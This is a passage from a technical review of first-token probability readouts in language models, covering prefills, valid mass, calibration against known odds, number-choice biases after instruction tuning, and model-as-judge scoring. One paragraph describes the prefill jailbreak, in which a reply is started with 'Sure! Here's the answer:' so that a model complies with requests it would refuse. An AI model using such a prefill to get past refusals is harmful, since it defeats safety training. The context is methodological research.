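A readout that skips the reasoning tag may still land on the first word of the reasoning instead of the answer. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied the first token after any leading whitespace and reasoning tags. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the most probable first token had an average probability of 99.5% for Gemma4-31B-it, 97.4% for Qwen3.6-27B, and between 57% and 77% for four older models. This token was typically an opener such as "First", "Let" or "To". If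 the top token is an opener, the possible answers share at most 0.5% of the probability on average for Gemma and 2.6% for Qwen.

Kim and No then made the models start with their twentieth most probable token instead. Gemma's accuracy fell only from 96.66% to 96.63%, although that token normally had a probability of about three in ten million. Qwen's fell from 96.4% to 90.1%. A model can therefore give almost all the probability to one opening token even when that token has little effect on whether the model reaches the right answer.

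These prompts asked the models to solve problems, so the results don't show that the same models would ignore an instruction to reply with one digit. The eight models that Martorell and Bianchi tested followed such an instruction almost perfectly. But training may be making models' opening words less varied. When Kim and No trained a model by rewarding correct solutions, the probability of its most likely opening word rose steadily. The training method gives every token in a successful reply the same credit, including a generic first word.

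A single missing space can put the readout in the wrong place. Some chat templates, the fixed text that software places around each turn of a conversation, leave out the space that a model expects before its reply. Guo and colleagues found that, on the forecasting prompt, Mistral-7B's most probable first token was a bare space marker on 30 of 64 items. Falcon-7B's was a space on 35 items and a line break on the other 29. Adding a space to the prompt put a digit at the reading position for both models.

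### Stricter instructions and prefills

The simplest way to reduce mismatches is to tell the model what format to answer in. Wang and colleagues tried several instructions, from "select one of the listed options" to "start your answer with a single letter". The stricter wording reduced mismatches on the survey questions for five of the six models. Including a sample question produced more mismatches than the strictest instruction did, again for five of the six models.

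A prefill supplies the first words of the model's reply. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) compared the two remedies on eight instruction-tuned models and 14 multiple-choice benchmarks. The instruction was to answer only with one of the options, and the prefill was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: ". The table shows MMLU results for the four models whose first tokens the paper examines most fully.

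| Model | Top token is an option letter | Same, with prefill | Readout accuracy | With instruction | With prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% |

The prefill raised every model's average accuracy across the benchmarks, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Gemma-2-9B gained the most, going from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU. The instruction alone brought it to 70.2%, so most of that improvement didn't need a prefill. But on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the instruction lowered accuracy for six of the eight models, by 12 to 30 points. The prefill lowered accuracy in only seven of the 112 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was from 77.5% to 64.3%, for Gemma-7B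 on Moral Stories.

A readout can choose well even when the model would rarely start its answer with a letter. Without a prefill, Llama-3.1-8B's top token was an option letter on only 2.4% of the questions in SciQ, another science benchmark, but the most probable letter was correct on 97.1% of the questions. In Guo and colleagues' forecasts, by contrast, the readout without a prefill was no better than guessing. A low share of valid first tokens is therefore a reason to check the readout, but not enough to tell whether it is accurate.

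With the prefill, Llama's top token was a valid letter on 99.3% of MMLU questions, so choosing from only the letters should give almost the same accuracy as choosing from the whole vocabulary. But the paper reports 68.4% for the letters and 64.0% for the whole vocabulary. The gap may be because the two calculations treated spellings with leading spaces differently.

The prefill also made the continuations less varied. Cappelletti and colleagues divide the number of different second tokens by the percentage of replies that start with a valid letter. Multiplying their ratio by that percentage gives about 40 different second tokens for Llama on MMLU without the prefill and about 5 with it. This suggests that the letters no longer began ordinary sentences. But it doesn't show that the rest of each reply agreed with its letter, because the measure ignores what the second tokens mean.

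On the forecasting prompt, Guo and colleagues prefilled the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about ". This raised the median valid mass from below one half to above it for all nine models they scored. Mistral-7B's median was 0.99, but seven of its 64 items stayed below one half, the lowest at 0.002. A stricter prompt, which marked off the quoted question and asked the model not to answer it, worked less well. With Qwen3-4B, it left 43 of 64 items below one half, compared with two for the prefill.

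A prefill may bring the answer to the first position without making the model stop after it, which a first-token readout would not detect. In Ansari's tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct almost never stopped after a bare integer on the scale from 1 to 5 or on any longer scale, up to 1 to 100. Gemma-2-2b-it had a milder form of the problem, with a valid mass for complete answers of 0.026 on the scale from 1 to 30.

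### Whether a prefill changes the answer

A prefill can reveal an answer that the model was about to give after some introductory words, or it can lead the model to a different answer. If *o* stands for the ways in which a model might open its reply to a question *q*, the probability that it writes the answer *a* is

$$\Pr(a \mid q) = \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid q)\,\Pr(a \mid q, o)$$

A prefill *f* replaces this sum with the single term $\Pr(a \mid q, f)$. The two are equal if the answer doesn't depend on the opening, but they can differ greatly otherwise, especially when the model would almost never have generated *f* itself.

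For Ansari's random integers from 1 to 30, a prefill left the most likely answer unchanged in two models and changed it in a third. Gemma-3-4b-it gave 17 a probability of 0.997 without the prefill and 1.000 with it. For Qwen3-4B, the probability of 17 rose from 0.919 to 0.980. Qwen3-1.7B gave 12 a probability of 0.807 without a prefill, but gave 15 a probability of 0.993 with the prefill "Answer: ". The total variation distance between those two distributions is at least 0.80. The valid mass was 1.000 both times, so Qwen3-1.7B was already replying with a bare integer and the prefill had no introduction to skip.

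Cappelletti and colleagues took prefilling from attacks on safety training, in which someone starts a model's reply with words such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" so that it complies with a request it would have refused. A prefill could likewise make Llama2-7b-Chat answer the survey questions it refused, and the readout would then hide its usual refusal.

In the forecasting study, the prefilled readout described the models' written forecasts poorly but was more useful for predicting the reader's success. Guo and colleagues compared the readout with the forecasts that four models wrote when free to continue. The written forecasts were worse at separating the reader's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUC 0.077 lower on average. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages, so its written forecasts could hardly separate easy questions from hard ones. Part of the gap may come from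 resolution, because the readout is an average that can take any value, while a written forecast is one of five numbers.

The exact wording of the prefill made little difference in that study. Replacing the long phrase with "Number: " changed the average AUC for the three Qwen3 models by about 0.001. This supports the readout as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the readout matches the answer a model would write without a prefill. Testing that requires sampling some replies without a prefill and comparing their answers with the readout.

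Cappelletti and colleagues compared the prefilled readout with free-form replies on three benchmarks, using other models to extract the chosen options from the replies, and found that the readout was often more accurate. Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the readout gives the answer the model would have written, because a difference in accuracy means that at least some of the answers differ. If a readout scores two percentage points higher than the written replies, the two must disagree on at least 2% of the questions.

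### Why valid mass does not measure correctness

When valid mass is high, the answer read from the probabilities is more likely to match the one the model writes, because little probability is left for other openings. Whether the answer is correct depends on how the model divides that mass among the options. A model can put 0.999 of its probability on A, B, C and D and still give most of it to the wrong letter on every question.

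Wiegreffe and colleagues varied the prompt format and the number of worked examples, then calculated the rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between valid mass and accuracy for each model. On MMLU, the correlation was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, both trained to follow instructions. It was −0.84 for two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B. The larger base model GPT-3 davinci had a correlation of 0.45 on MMLU and −0.62 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

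Listing the options raises the valid mass for almost any model. A likely explanation is that it also makes the prompt less like ordinary text, which can hurt the performance of a model trained only to continue text. The paper therefore recommends leaving the options out for base models and listing them with letters for instruction-tuned ones. All six models date from 2022 or earlier, and FLAN-T5's training included two of the three benchmarks, so the exact correlations may not hold for current models.

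Guo and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models. Deleting the quoted exam instruction raised the median valid mass of the three Qwen3 models above 0.9998 without a prefill. But the resulting forecasts had a lower AUC than the prefilled ones, by an average of 0.049 across the Qwen3 models and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The prefilled forecasts were also poor as probabilities. The study measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The prefill cut the Qwen3 average from 0.475 to 0.254, but forecasting 50% for every passage would have scored 0.250.

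## Comparison with known odds

Each face of a fair die has a probability of 1/6, so a researcher can check a language model's readout by measuring its distance from the correct distribution. Ratings and opinions rarely have a correct distribution to compare against.

If the readout doesn't match the known odds, either it doesn't reflect how often the model would write each answer, or the readout is accurate and the model's own probabilities differ from the odds.

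Both cases seem to occur in the results of *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model for die rolls, coin flips and other chance outcomes, and collected five replies to each of two wordings. Both models answered 4 to every request for a die roll. GPT-4.1's average probability for that answer was 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt called the die fair, which is consistent with its replies. DeepSeek's reported probability was only about 0.3 under the plainer wording. At that probability, all five replies would be 4 less than 1% of the time, so the replies probably came from a different distribution than the reported figure suggests.

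### Odds given in the prompt

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) uses unfinished sentences whose numbers determine the odds. In one, someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the sentence stops just before naming the marble's colour. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, but the correct probability is 50.3%.

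Five templates, 300 pairs of numbers and 110 ordered pairs of colours produced 165,000 such problems. The researchers also used 33,600 word problems, on questions such as which species of tree lightning struck, and 4,500 problems whose answer was a number drawn uniformly from a short interval. For each colour, they added up the probabilities of four spellings, with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space. They tested eight open-weight models in base and instruction-tuned versions, plus four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. In the prompts for the tuned models, they explicitly asked for calibrated probabilities.

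For a single problem, the paper's error measure is the straight-line distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. With two options and no missing mass, this is 1.41 times the total variation distance. The table compares some of the tuned models with simple rules.

| Model or rule | Error on colours | Error on word problems |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on the likelier option, always | 0.15 | 0.17 |
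| Random shares between 27% and 73% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 100% on the likelier option, always | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.55 | 0.57 |

On both sets of problems, every model did worse than randomly generated probabilities that were fairly close to even, mostly because the models put too much probability on their top answer. On the interval problems, tuned models gave their top answer an average probability of 66% and base models gave theirs 28%, while the correct value was 23%.

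The colour words and their order also affected the answers. When the prompt listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, even when there were more white marbles. With white first, it tended to choose the more numerous colour.

The word-problem errors are harder to interpret because Lovering and colleagues did not rescale the probabilities to sum to 1 over the valid options. A model that gave 0.17 and 0.33 to options with true odds of 0.34 and 0.66 would have the right ratio but still get an error of 0.37. The OpenAI models put much less probability on the valid options in the word problems than in the colour problems, so part of their word-problem error comes from that shortfall. In the colour problems, they put almost all their probability on the valid options, so the errors there come from getting the odds wrong.

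### Stated and implied odds

A model may give the correct odds when asked and still not follow them when it continues a text. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*. They gave models the same scenario as a multiple-choice question about the probability of an outcome and as an unfinished text that stopped just before the outcome. The revised version of the paper covers ten open-weight models available in late 2025.

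The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the valid outcomes to sum to 1 and reported how much probability they had discarded. The discarded probability averaged at most 0.02 for dice. It reached 0.25 for Mistral Small on medical scenarios, where the model tended to put asterisks before a diagnosis to make it bold.

In one medical scenario, a prompt listed the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff inside and outside surgical wards, along with the share of staff in each group. These numbers imply that a randomly chosen worker has a 14.6% chance of burnout and a 10.5% chance of anxiety. When asked for the chance of anxiety, Llama-3.3-70B assigned the correct option a probability of 99.96%. But when it had to complete a sentence naming the worker's most likely condition, it assigned "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%.

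This is an error, since burnout is more likely. But the sentence also requires more calculation than the multiple-choice question, which needs one weighted average rather than three and a comparison between them. Only the model's top answer is a fair test on the sentence, because the correct completion is the most likely condition, and a perfect model would put all its probability on "burnout" rather than spread it in proportion to the rates.

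The dice scenarios are a cleaner test of the distribution. For a single roll, Llama-3.3-70B's probabilities were almost uniform. When the text mentioned an earlier, independent roll, they shifted towards or away from that roll's result. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave the face 4 a probability of 0.96. This difference could come from the models or the prompts, since Llama was continuing a story about a die and GPT-4.1 was asked to roll one.

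Labels also affected the probabilities. When Mondal and colleagues described six lettered options as equally likely, the ten models assigned "A" probabilities from 0.24 to 0.79, instead of the correct 0.17.

### Tests of newer models

Many of the models in these studies are now old, but later models have also failed when asked to draw at random. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. For each distribution, they sent each model 1,000 separate requests for a single number and applied a statistical test to the answers. Ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the best model passed 40% of the tests and the median model passed 7%.

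Counting written answers avoids any doubt about the readout, and it works for models whose probabilities aren't available. But a pass rate doesn't measure the size of the errors. With 1,000 draws from a coin that should land heads 70% of the time, the test rejects any share of heads outside roughly 66% to 74%. A model whose share is slightly outside that range fails, and so does one that always answers heads.

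*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the size of the errors, mainly for the older GPT-4o. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. It switched to B when the percentages were swapped, so it used the instruction only to pick the likelier answer.

Raising the temperature does not fix the problem because the gap between the top two logits is too large. It was at least 3.75 and exceeded 14 for some targets. A 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so a gap of 14 would require a temperature of about 17, while OpenAI's API allows at most 2.

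GPT-4o did much better when asked to describe the distribution in one reply, as a list of examples or a set of probabilities. Over five tasks, the average total variation distance was 0.03 for descriptions and 0.52 for repeated single answers. The user had already specified the distribution, so the model may have done little more than copy it, which makes the result limited evidence of what the model knows. The result does show that a first-token readout and a request for percentages can give very different distributions for the same question.

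### Random integers before and after tuning

Ansari measured how instruction tuning changes the probabilities, using the complete-answer calculation described earlier. He compared the base and tuned versions of 15 models with up to 8 billion parameters, asking each for a random integer. For the range from 1 to 30, all 15 models were further from the uniform distribution after tuning. The smallest increase in total variation distance was from 0.145 to 0.260, for SmolLM2-1.7B, and the largest was from 0.135 to 0.966, for gemma-3-4b. The maximum possible distance for 30 numbers is 0.967, which a model reaches by always giving the same answer.

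Tuned models almost never chose the lowest or highest number in any range. Base models already chose these endpoints less often than other numbers, at 0.30 to 0.60 times the average rate, but they showed no clear tendency to avoid multiples of 10. On the range from 1 to 30, excluding the endpoints, base models chose multiples of 10 at 1.12 times their fair share, and tuned models at 0.06 times. Only 10 and 20 count in that range, but tuned models avoided the nine multiples between 1 and 100 even more strongly, at 0.00 times their fair share compared with 0.92 before tuning.

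Models share a favourite number in some ranges but not in others. The table covers 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format, and 16 base models. The distances from uniform are medians.

| Range | Most common favourite after tuning | Combinations sharing it | Distance, base | Distance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 1 to 10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
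| 1 to 20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1 to 30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 1 to 100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 0.24 | 0.84 |

On the short ranges, 3 and 7 are the favourites of most tuned models and the most common favourites among base models. Above 10, favourites vary, and tuning does not consistently raise the probability of any one number. On the range from 1 to 30, tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten models and lowered it in five.

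People favour certain numbers too. Ansari cites pooled surveys in which 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. GPT-4o's preference for 7 is much stronger. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a random number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 97% of the time.

The concentration comes from the model's own probabilities, not from the sampling settings. On the range from 1 to 30, Ansari compared each full distribution with the one left after top-p truncation at 0.95, which removes the least likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, truncation moved the distributions away from uniform by a median of only 0.035, and by at most 0.082.

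Ansari suggests rescaling the probabilities over the valid numbers and sampling from the result, but this can't make the choice fair because it keeps the ratios between their probabilities. A model that gives 17 a probability of 0.98 would still choose 17 at least 98% of the time. His other suggestion, to use an external random number generator, does solve the problem.

A uniform readout can also be misleading. The base version of Mistral-7B had a distance of 0.061, lower than that of any model Ansari kept in his main analysis, but its valid mass was 0.027. He excluded the model because the result described less than 3% of its replies.

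The base and tuned models also received different prompts, which weakens the comparison between them. The prompts for base models contained two worked examples, while those for tuned models contained an instruction in a chat format and the start of the reply. In one experiment, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights. They started with the base model's weights and added a fraction of the difference between the tuned and base weights. For Qwen2.5, the average distance from five target distributions rose from 0.198 with the base weights to 0.459 with the full difference added.

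They also tested OLMo-2, whose developers released a version after each training stage. The distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after successive stages of tuning. Further training on code didn't increase the distance for Qwen2.5, which went from 0.203 to 0.168. The concentration therefore seems to come from training to follow instructions rather than from more training in general.

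### What this means for rating scales

If a tuned model gives 3 or 7 the highest probability when nothing favours any answer, the same preference could pull its ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 towards those numbers, especially when the text gives little evidence for any rating. If the model also gives the endpoints too little probability, the best and worst texts could look more ordinary than its other ratings would suggest.

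But the models in these studies had to pick random numbers, whereas rating requires a judgement. A model that never picks 1 at random may still give 1 to a terrible essay. In one of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o had to choose the first and last of five options half the time each, and it chose the first in every call. Its preferences did not stop it from using an endpoint when instructed to. The preference for "A" among equally likely letters is also a preference for an endpoint, the opposite of what Ansari found with numbers.

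Using the probabilities from a random-number prompt to correct ratings would be a mistake, because the wording, answer labels and prefill can all change a model's preferences. Each rating prompt therefore needs its own control.

### Neutral-item controls

One control is to keep the rating prompt exactly as it is and replace the item with something that should not favour any answer, such as an empty string or "N/A". *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach for classification. It reads the probabilities for the neutral input, divides the real item's probabilities by them, and rescales. For an item *x* and a neutral item *n*, the corrected share of answer *i* is

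$$\frac{P(i \mid x)/P(i \mid n)}{\sum_{j \in A} P(j \mid x)/P(j \mid n)}$$

where *A* is the answer set. Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting logits, so the correction rests on a particular assumption about how the logits arise. It treats each one as the sum of a part that depends on the item and a bias that does not:

$$z_i(x) = s_i(x) + b_i$$

If the neutral item gives every answer the same *s*, its probabilities are proportional to $e^{b_i}$, and dividing another item's probabilities by them leaves only the part that depends on that item. The correction therefore works only if the bias is the same for every item and the neutral item is in fact neutral.

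The second condition is hard to meet for ratings. A blank page is neutral when the question is whether a film review is positive, but it is a very poor summary. The table applies the correction to the summary from the first section, which had an expected score of 3.66, using two invented sets of probabilities for the neutral item.

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
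| Summary, uncorrected | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 3.66 |
| Neutral item, general preference for 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3.10 |
| Summary, corrected with that item | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 3.99 |
| Blank page, judged as a bad summary | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.61 |
| Summary, corrected with the blank page | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 4.21 |

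In the first case, the correction removes a preference for the number 3, as intended. In the second, the low ratings are a reasonable judgement of a blank page, but the correction treats them as bias and raises the summary's score to 4.21. The researcher can't tell from the numbers alone which case applies. She can try several neutral items, such as an empty string, "N/A" and a placeholder sentence, and check whether their distributions are similar. If they aren't, the correction depends on her arbitrary choice of item. Similar distributions are reassuring but not conclusive, because the model could judge all the items to be bad summaries.

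Very small neutral probabilities also make the correction unreliable. Suppose "3" and "5" have shares of 0.30 and 0.01 for a text, and 0.30 and 0.0001 for the neutral item. Before the correction, "3" is 30 times as likely as "5", but dividing by the neutral shares makes "5" 100 times as likely as "3". A small error in the neutral share of "5" can therefore change the result a lot, and an API that returns only the top few tokens may not report that token's probability at all. In such cases it is safer to publish the neutral distribution next to the ratings than to divide by it.

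Researchers can check for a preference for particular digits without a neutral item by reversing the scale. They ask for ratings once with 5 as the best and once with 1 as the best, then convert the second set back to the original direction. Ratings based on the text should match after conversion, while a preference for the digit 4 would appear as a 4 in the first set and a 2 in the second. The check can miss a preference for 3, which is the midpoint of both scales, and it works only if the model follows the reversed instruction.

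## Comparison with human ratings

Researchers compare a model's ratings with people's judgements when there are no known odds to check the ratings against. Most of this work concerns model judges, which are language models that grade text written by other models. The usual test is whether a judge gives the higher score to whichever of two replies people preferred.

### From a distribution to one score

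The expected score, which *G-Eval* introduced for model judges, can separate replies that have the same most probable score. If the judge wrote only its most probable score, the three replies below would all get a 4. Their probabilities are invented.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Top score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 |
| B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |
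| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4 | 3.75 |

The expected score puts A above B because the judge's second choice was 5 for A and 3 for B.

The order of B and C is less certain because the mean treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose a 1 means that a reply is dangerous, and the researcher thinks the step from 1 to 2 matters three times as much as any other. She would then count a rating of 1 as −1, which lowers C's expected score to 3.35, below B's, even though the judge's probabilities haven't changed. The top score and the median don't need the assumption of equal steps because they depend only on the order of the ratings.

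### The mean against the top score

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the mean score with the most probable score on two sets of paired replies where the preferred reply was known. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. From MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, they took the 1,132 comparisons on which all the human raters agreed. A judge earned one point for picking the preferred reply, half a point for a tie and nothing for picking the other.

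The judges were GPT-4o, two small general models and Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained to grade text. Depending on the prompt, they scored one reply at a time from 1 to 9, scored both replies together, or chose the better reply. The mean was more accurate than the top score in 92 of the 120 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. The table shows RewardBench accuracy when the judges scored one reply at a time.

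| Judge | Top score, after reasoning | Mean, after reasoning | Top score, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, Llama's top scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and the mean chose the right reply in 69% of those. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so the expected gain is 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or about 6.7 points, close to the 7.1 points in the table. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 3.7 points, compared with an actual gain of 4.0. On pairs where the top scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

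Breaking ties with probabilities lowers a judge's score when the judge tends to favour the worse reply. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, Mistral-7B scored 51.0% when the researchers counted its written choice between two replies, and 39.3% when they used the probabilities. They showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The written choices probably changed with the order, which produced ties worth half a point, while the probabilities broke those ties mostly in favour of the worse reply.

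The mean is still needed on longer scales. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 20% of RewardBench pairs, partly because it tends to give round numbers. On MT-Bench, it gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036, compared with only 0.002 for the numbers next to them. Without reasoning, its accuracy on the longer scale was 81.7% using the most probable score and 86.7% using the mean, both lower than on the 9-point scale.

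Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried a cautious version of the mean, which subtracts a measure of how far the scores fall below it. In the example above, this would lower B to 3.14 and C to 2.52, putting C last because of its 20% chance of a very bad rating. The cautious version raised RewardBench accuracy by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. These gains are small, but they show that the plain mean isn't always the best summary.

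### Reasoning before the score

Asking the judge for a short explanation before the score narrowed the distribution. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for a single reply averaged 0.82 points on the 9-point scale without an explanation and 0.31 with one. Llama's fell from 0.81 to 0.48. Once the judge has argued for a particular score, the other scores become unlikely, as described earlier for readouts taken after a single chain of reasoning.

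Having the judge explain its reasoning leaves the mean with less information to use. Removing the explanation raised the four judges' accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when using the mean, but only 1.4 points when using the most probable score. For GPT-4o the difference was small, and its most probable scores were slightly better with reasoning.

When the judges had to choose between two replies, reasoning often helped. Using the mean, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2% with reasoning and 68.6% without. Prometheus scored 75.4% on MT-Bench with reasoning and 33.4% without, far worse than guessing. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that small models need reasoning to compare two texts at all, and that this benefit outweighs the information lost from the distribution.

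The experiments used one reasoning prompt for each setup and generated one explanation per judgement by greedy decoding. The results therefore don't show how well a judge would do with scores averaged over several explanations. They also come from older models, which wrote much shorter chains of reasoning than current reasoning models do.

The position of the readout matters more when the judge writes freely. The researchers used the fixed answer format to find the score where they could. Otherwise, they used the last position where the allowed answers held more than half the probability. If there was no such position, they recorded a 1, the worst possible score, so a formatting failure could look like a poor rating.

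### Judges whose expected scores fail

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) compared written and expected scores on ten sets of paired replies and seven sets of individual ratings in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They call methods that read a judge's probabilities or activations "Latent Judges". They broke ties at random when judges wrote scores from 1 to 10. The table gives average results, using Pearson correlation (from −1 to 1) for the individual ratings.

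| Judge | Pairs correct, written | Pairs correct, expected | Correlation with ratings, written | Correlation with ratings, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 0.36 | none |

For the first three judges, the expected score helped to tell two replies apart but barely changed the correlation with ratings, probably because a fraction of a point can decide a close pair but adds little to a correlation over replies that range from terrible to excellent. Some of the reference preferences and ratings came from GPT-4, so these results measure agreement with another model as well as with people.

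The paper attributes Qwen3's failure to poor calibration, but tokenisation could also explain it. The scale went up to 10, which Qwen3 splits into two tokens, so a next-token readout would count a 10 as a 1, the lowest rating. Phi-4 and Llama 3 encode 10 as a single token. The explanation also fits the researchers' test of ranking replies from 22 models, in which the rank correlation with the reference ranking was −0.15 for Qwen3's expected scores and 0.40 for its written scores.

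Prometheus failed because it didn't follow the prompt, which left no usable probability on the numbers. The same model reached 75.2% on RewardBench in Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, where a prefill put the score at the position being read. Its probabilities were informative in those tests, so it probably failed here because the probabilities were read at the wrong position.

Girrbach and colleagues' formula also does not divide by the valid mass, so a reply can get a lower score just because the judge put less probability on numbers.

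### Consistency between scores and comparisons

A judge can give one reply a higher score than another and still prefer the other when it sees them side by side. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in 10,800 pairs of replies to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote scores from 1 to 5, they conflicted with its direct comparisons on 23.3% of pairs. The rate was 15.8% with expected scores in the style of *G-Eval*, and 14.9% with *TrustJudge*'s own version, which uses a longer scale and normalises the probabilities. For GPT-4o, the three rates were 28.0%, 23.2% and 22.6%.

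Most of the improvement therefore comes from using the probabilities at all. Part of it also comes from the paper's definition of a conflict, which includes equal scores whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so any method that removes ties will reduce the rate. If 20% of pairs were ties of this kind, breaking them at random would cut the conflict rate by about 10 percentage points without adding information about quality.

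More consistent scores weren't always closer to the human-checked reference scores. With Llama-3.2-3B, *TrustJudge*'s score was closer to the reference than the written score was in 45% of comparisons on the 5-point scale and 55% on the 100-point scale.

The printed formula for the *TrustJudge* score applies a softmax to probabilities, which flattens them, as explained in the first section. On a 100-point scale, even if a judge put all its probability on one score, the formula would give that score a weight of only 2.7%, and every expected score would fall between 49.7 and 51.3. The paper's text describes converting the probabilities to logits first, which would give ordinary rescaling, so the text is a better guide than the formula for anyone reusing the method.

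The written scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason, conflicted with its comparisons on 58.8% of pairs, about twice the rate for Llama-3.1-8B. *TrustJudge* reduced this to 49.3%. The paper suggests that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge, but doesn't test this explanation.

### Combining several judges

If several judges score the same reply, a researcher can average their expected scores or combine their full distributions first. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with six small open-weight judges. A small network, trained on human ratings, sets each judge's weight for each reply. For each possible score, the method raises each judge's probability to the power of that judge's weight and multiplies the results together. It then rescales the products to sum to 1.

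Multiplying the judges' probabilities lets one confident judge almost rule out a score. Suppose two judges have equal weight, and one gives scores of 3 and 4 a probability of 0.50 each while the other gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Averaging gives the score of 4 a probability of 0.26, but multiplication gives it 0.09. *JudgeMoE* sharpens the result further with a temperature of 0.7.

Before combining judges, the researchers compared each judge's expected scores with its most probable scores on summaries, dialogue, explanations, translations and general helpfulness. The expected scores had a higher rank correlation with human ratings in most cases. No scale was best overall, and each of the five they tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, was best for at least one of the 30 combinations of judge and dataset.

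*JudgeMoE* had an average rank correlation of 0.383 with human ratings across ten test conditions, each a dataset with a particular scale. The average was 0.304 when the judges had equal weight and 0.341 for the best single judge in each condition. The advantage over the best single judge could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.088). After the researchers added six more conditions, the average advantage was 0.039, and *JudgeMoE* was ahead in 12 of the 16.

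The trained combination of judges did worse than the best single judge on dialogue at both scales and on translations rated from 1 to 5. On the translations, its correlation with human ratings was 0.038, compared with 0.141 for the best single judge. Removing weak judges and retraining raised it to 0.165. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78, so the six judges provide much less independent evidence than six judges with unrelated errors would.

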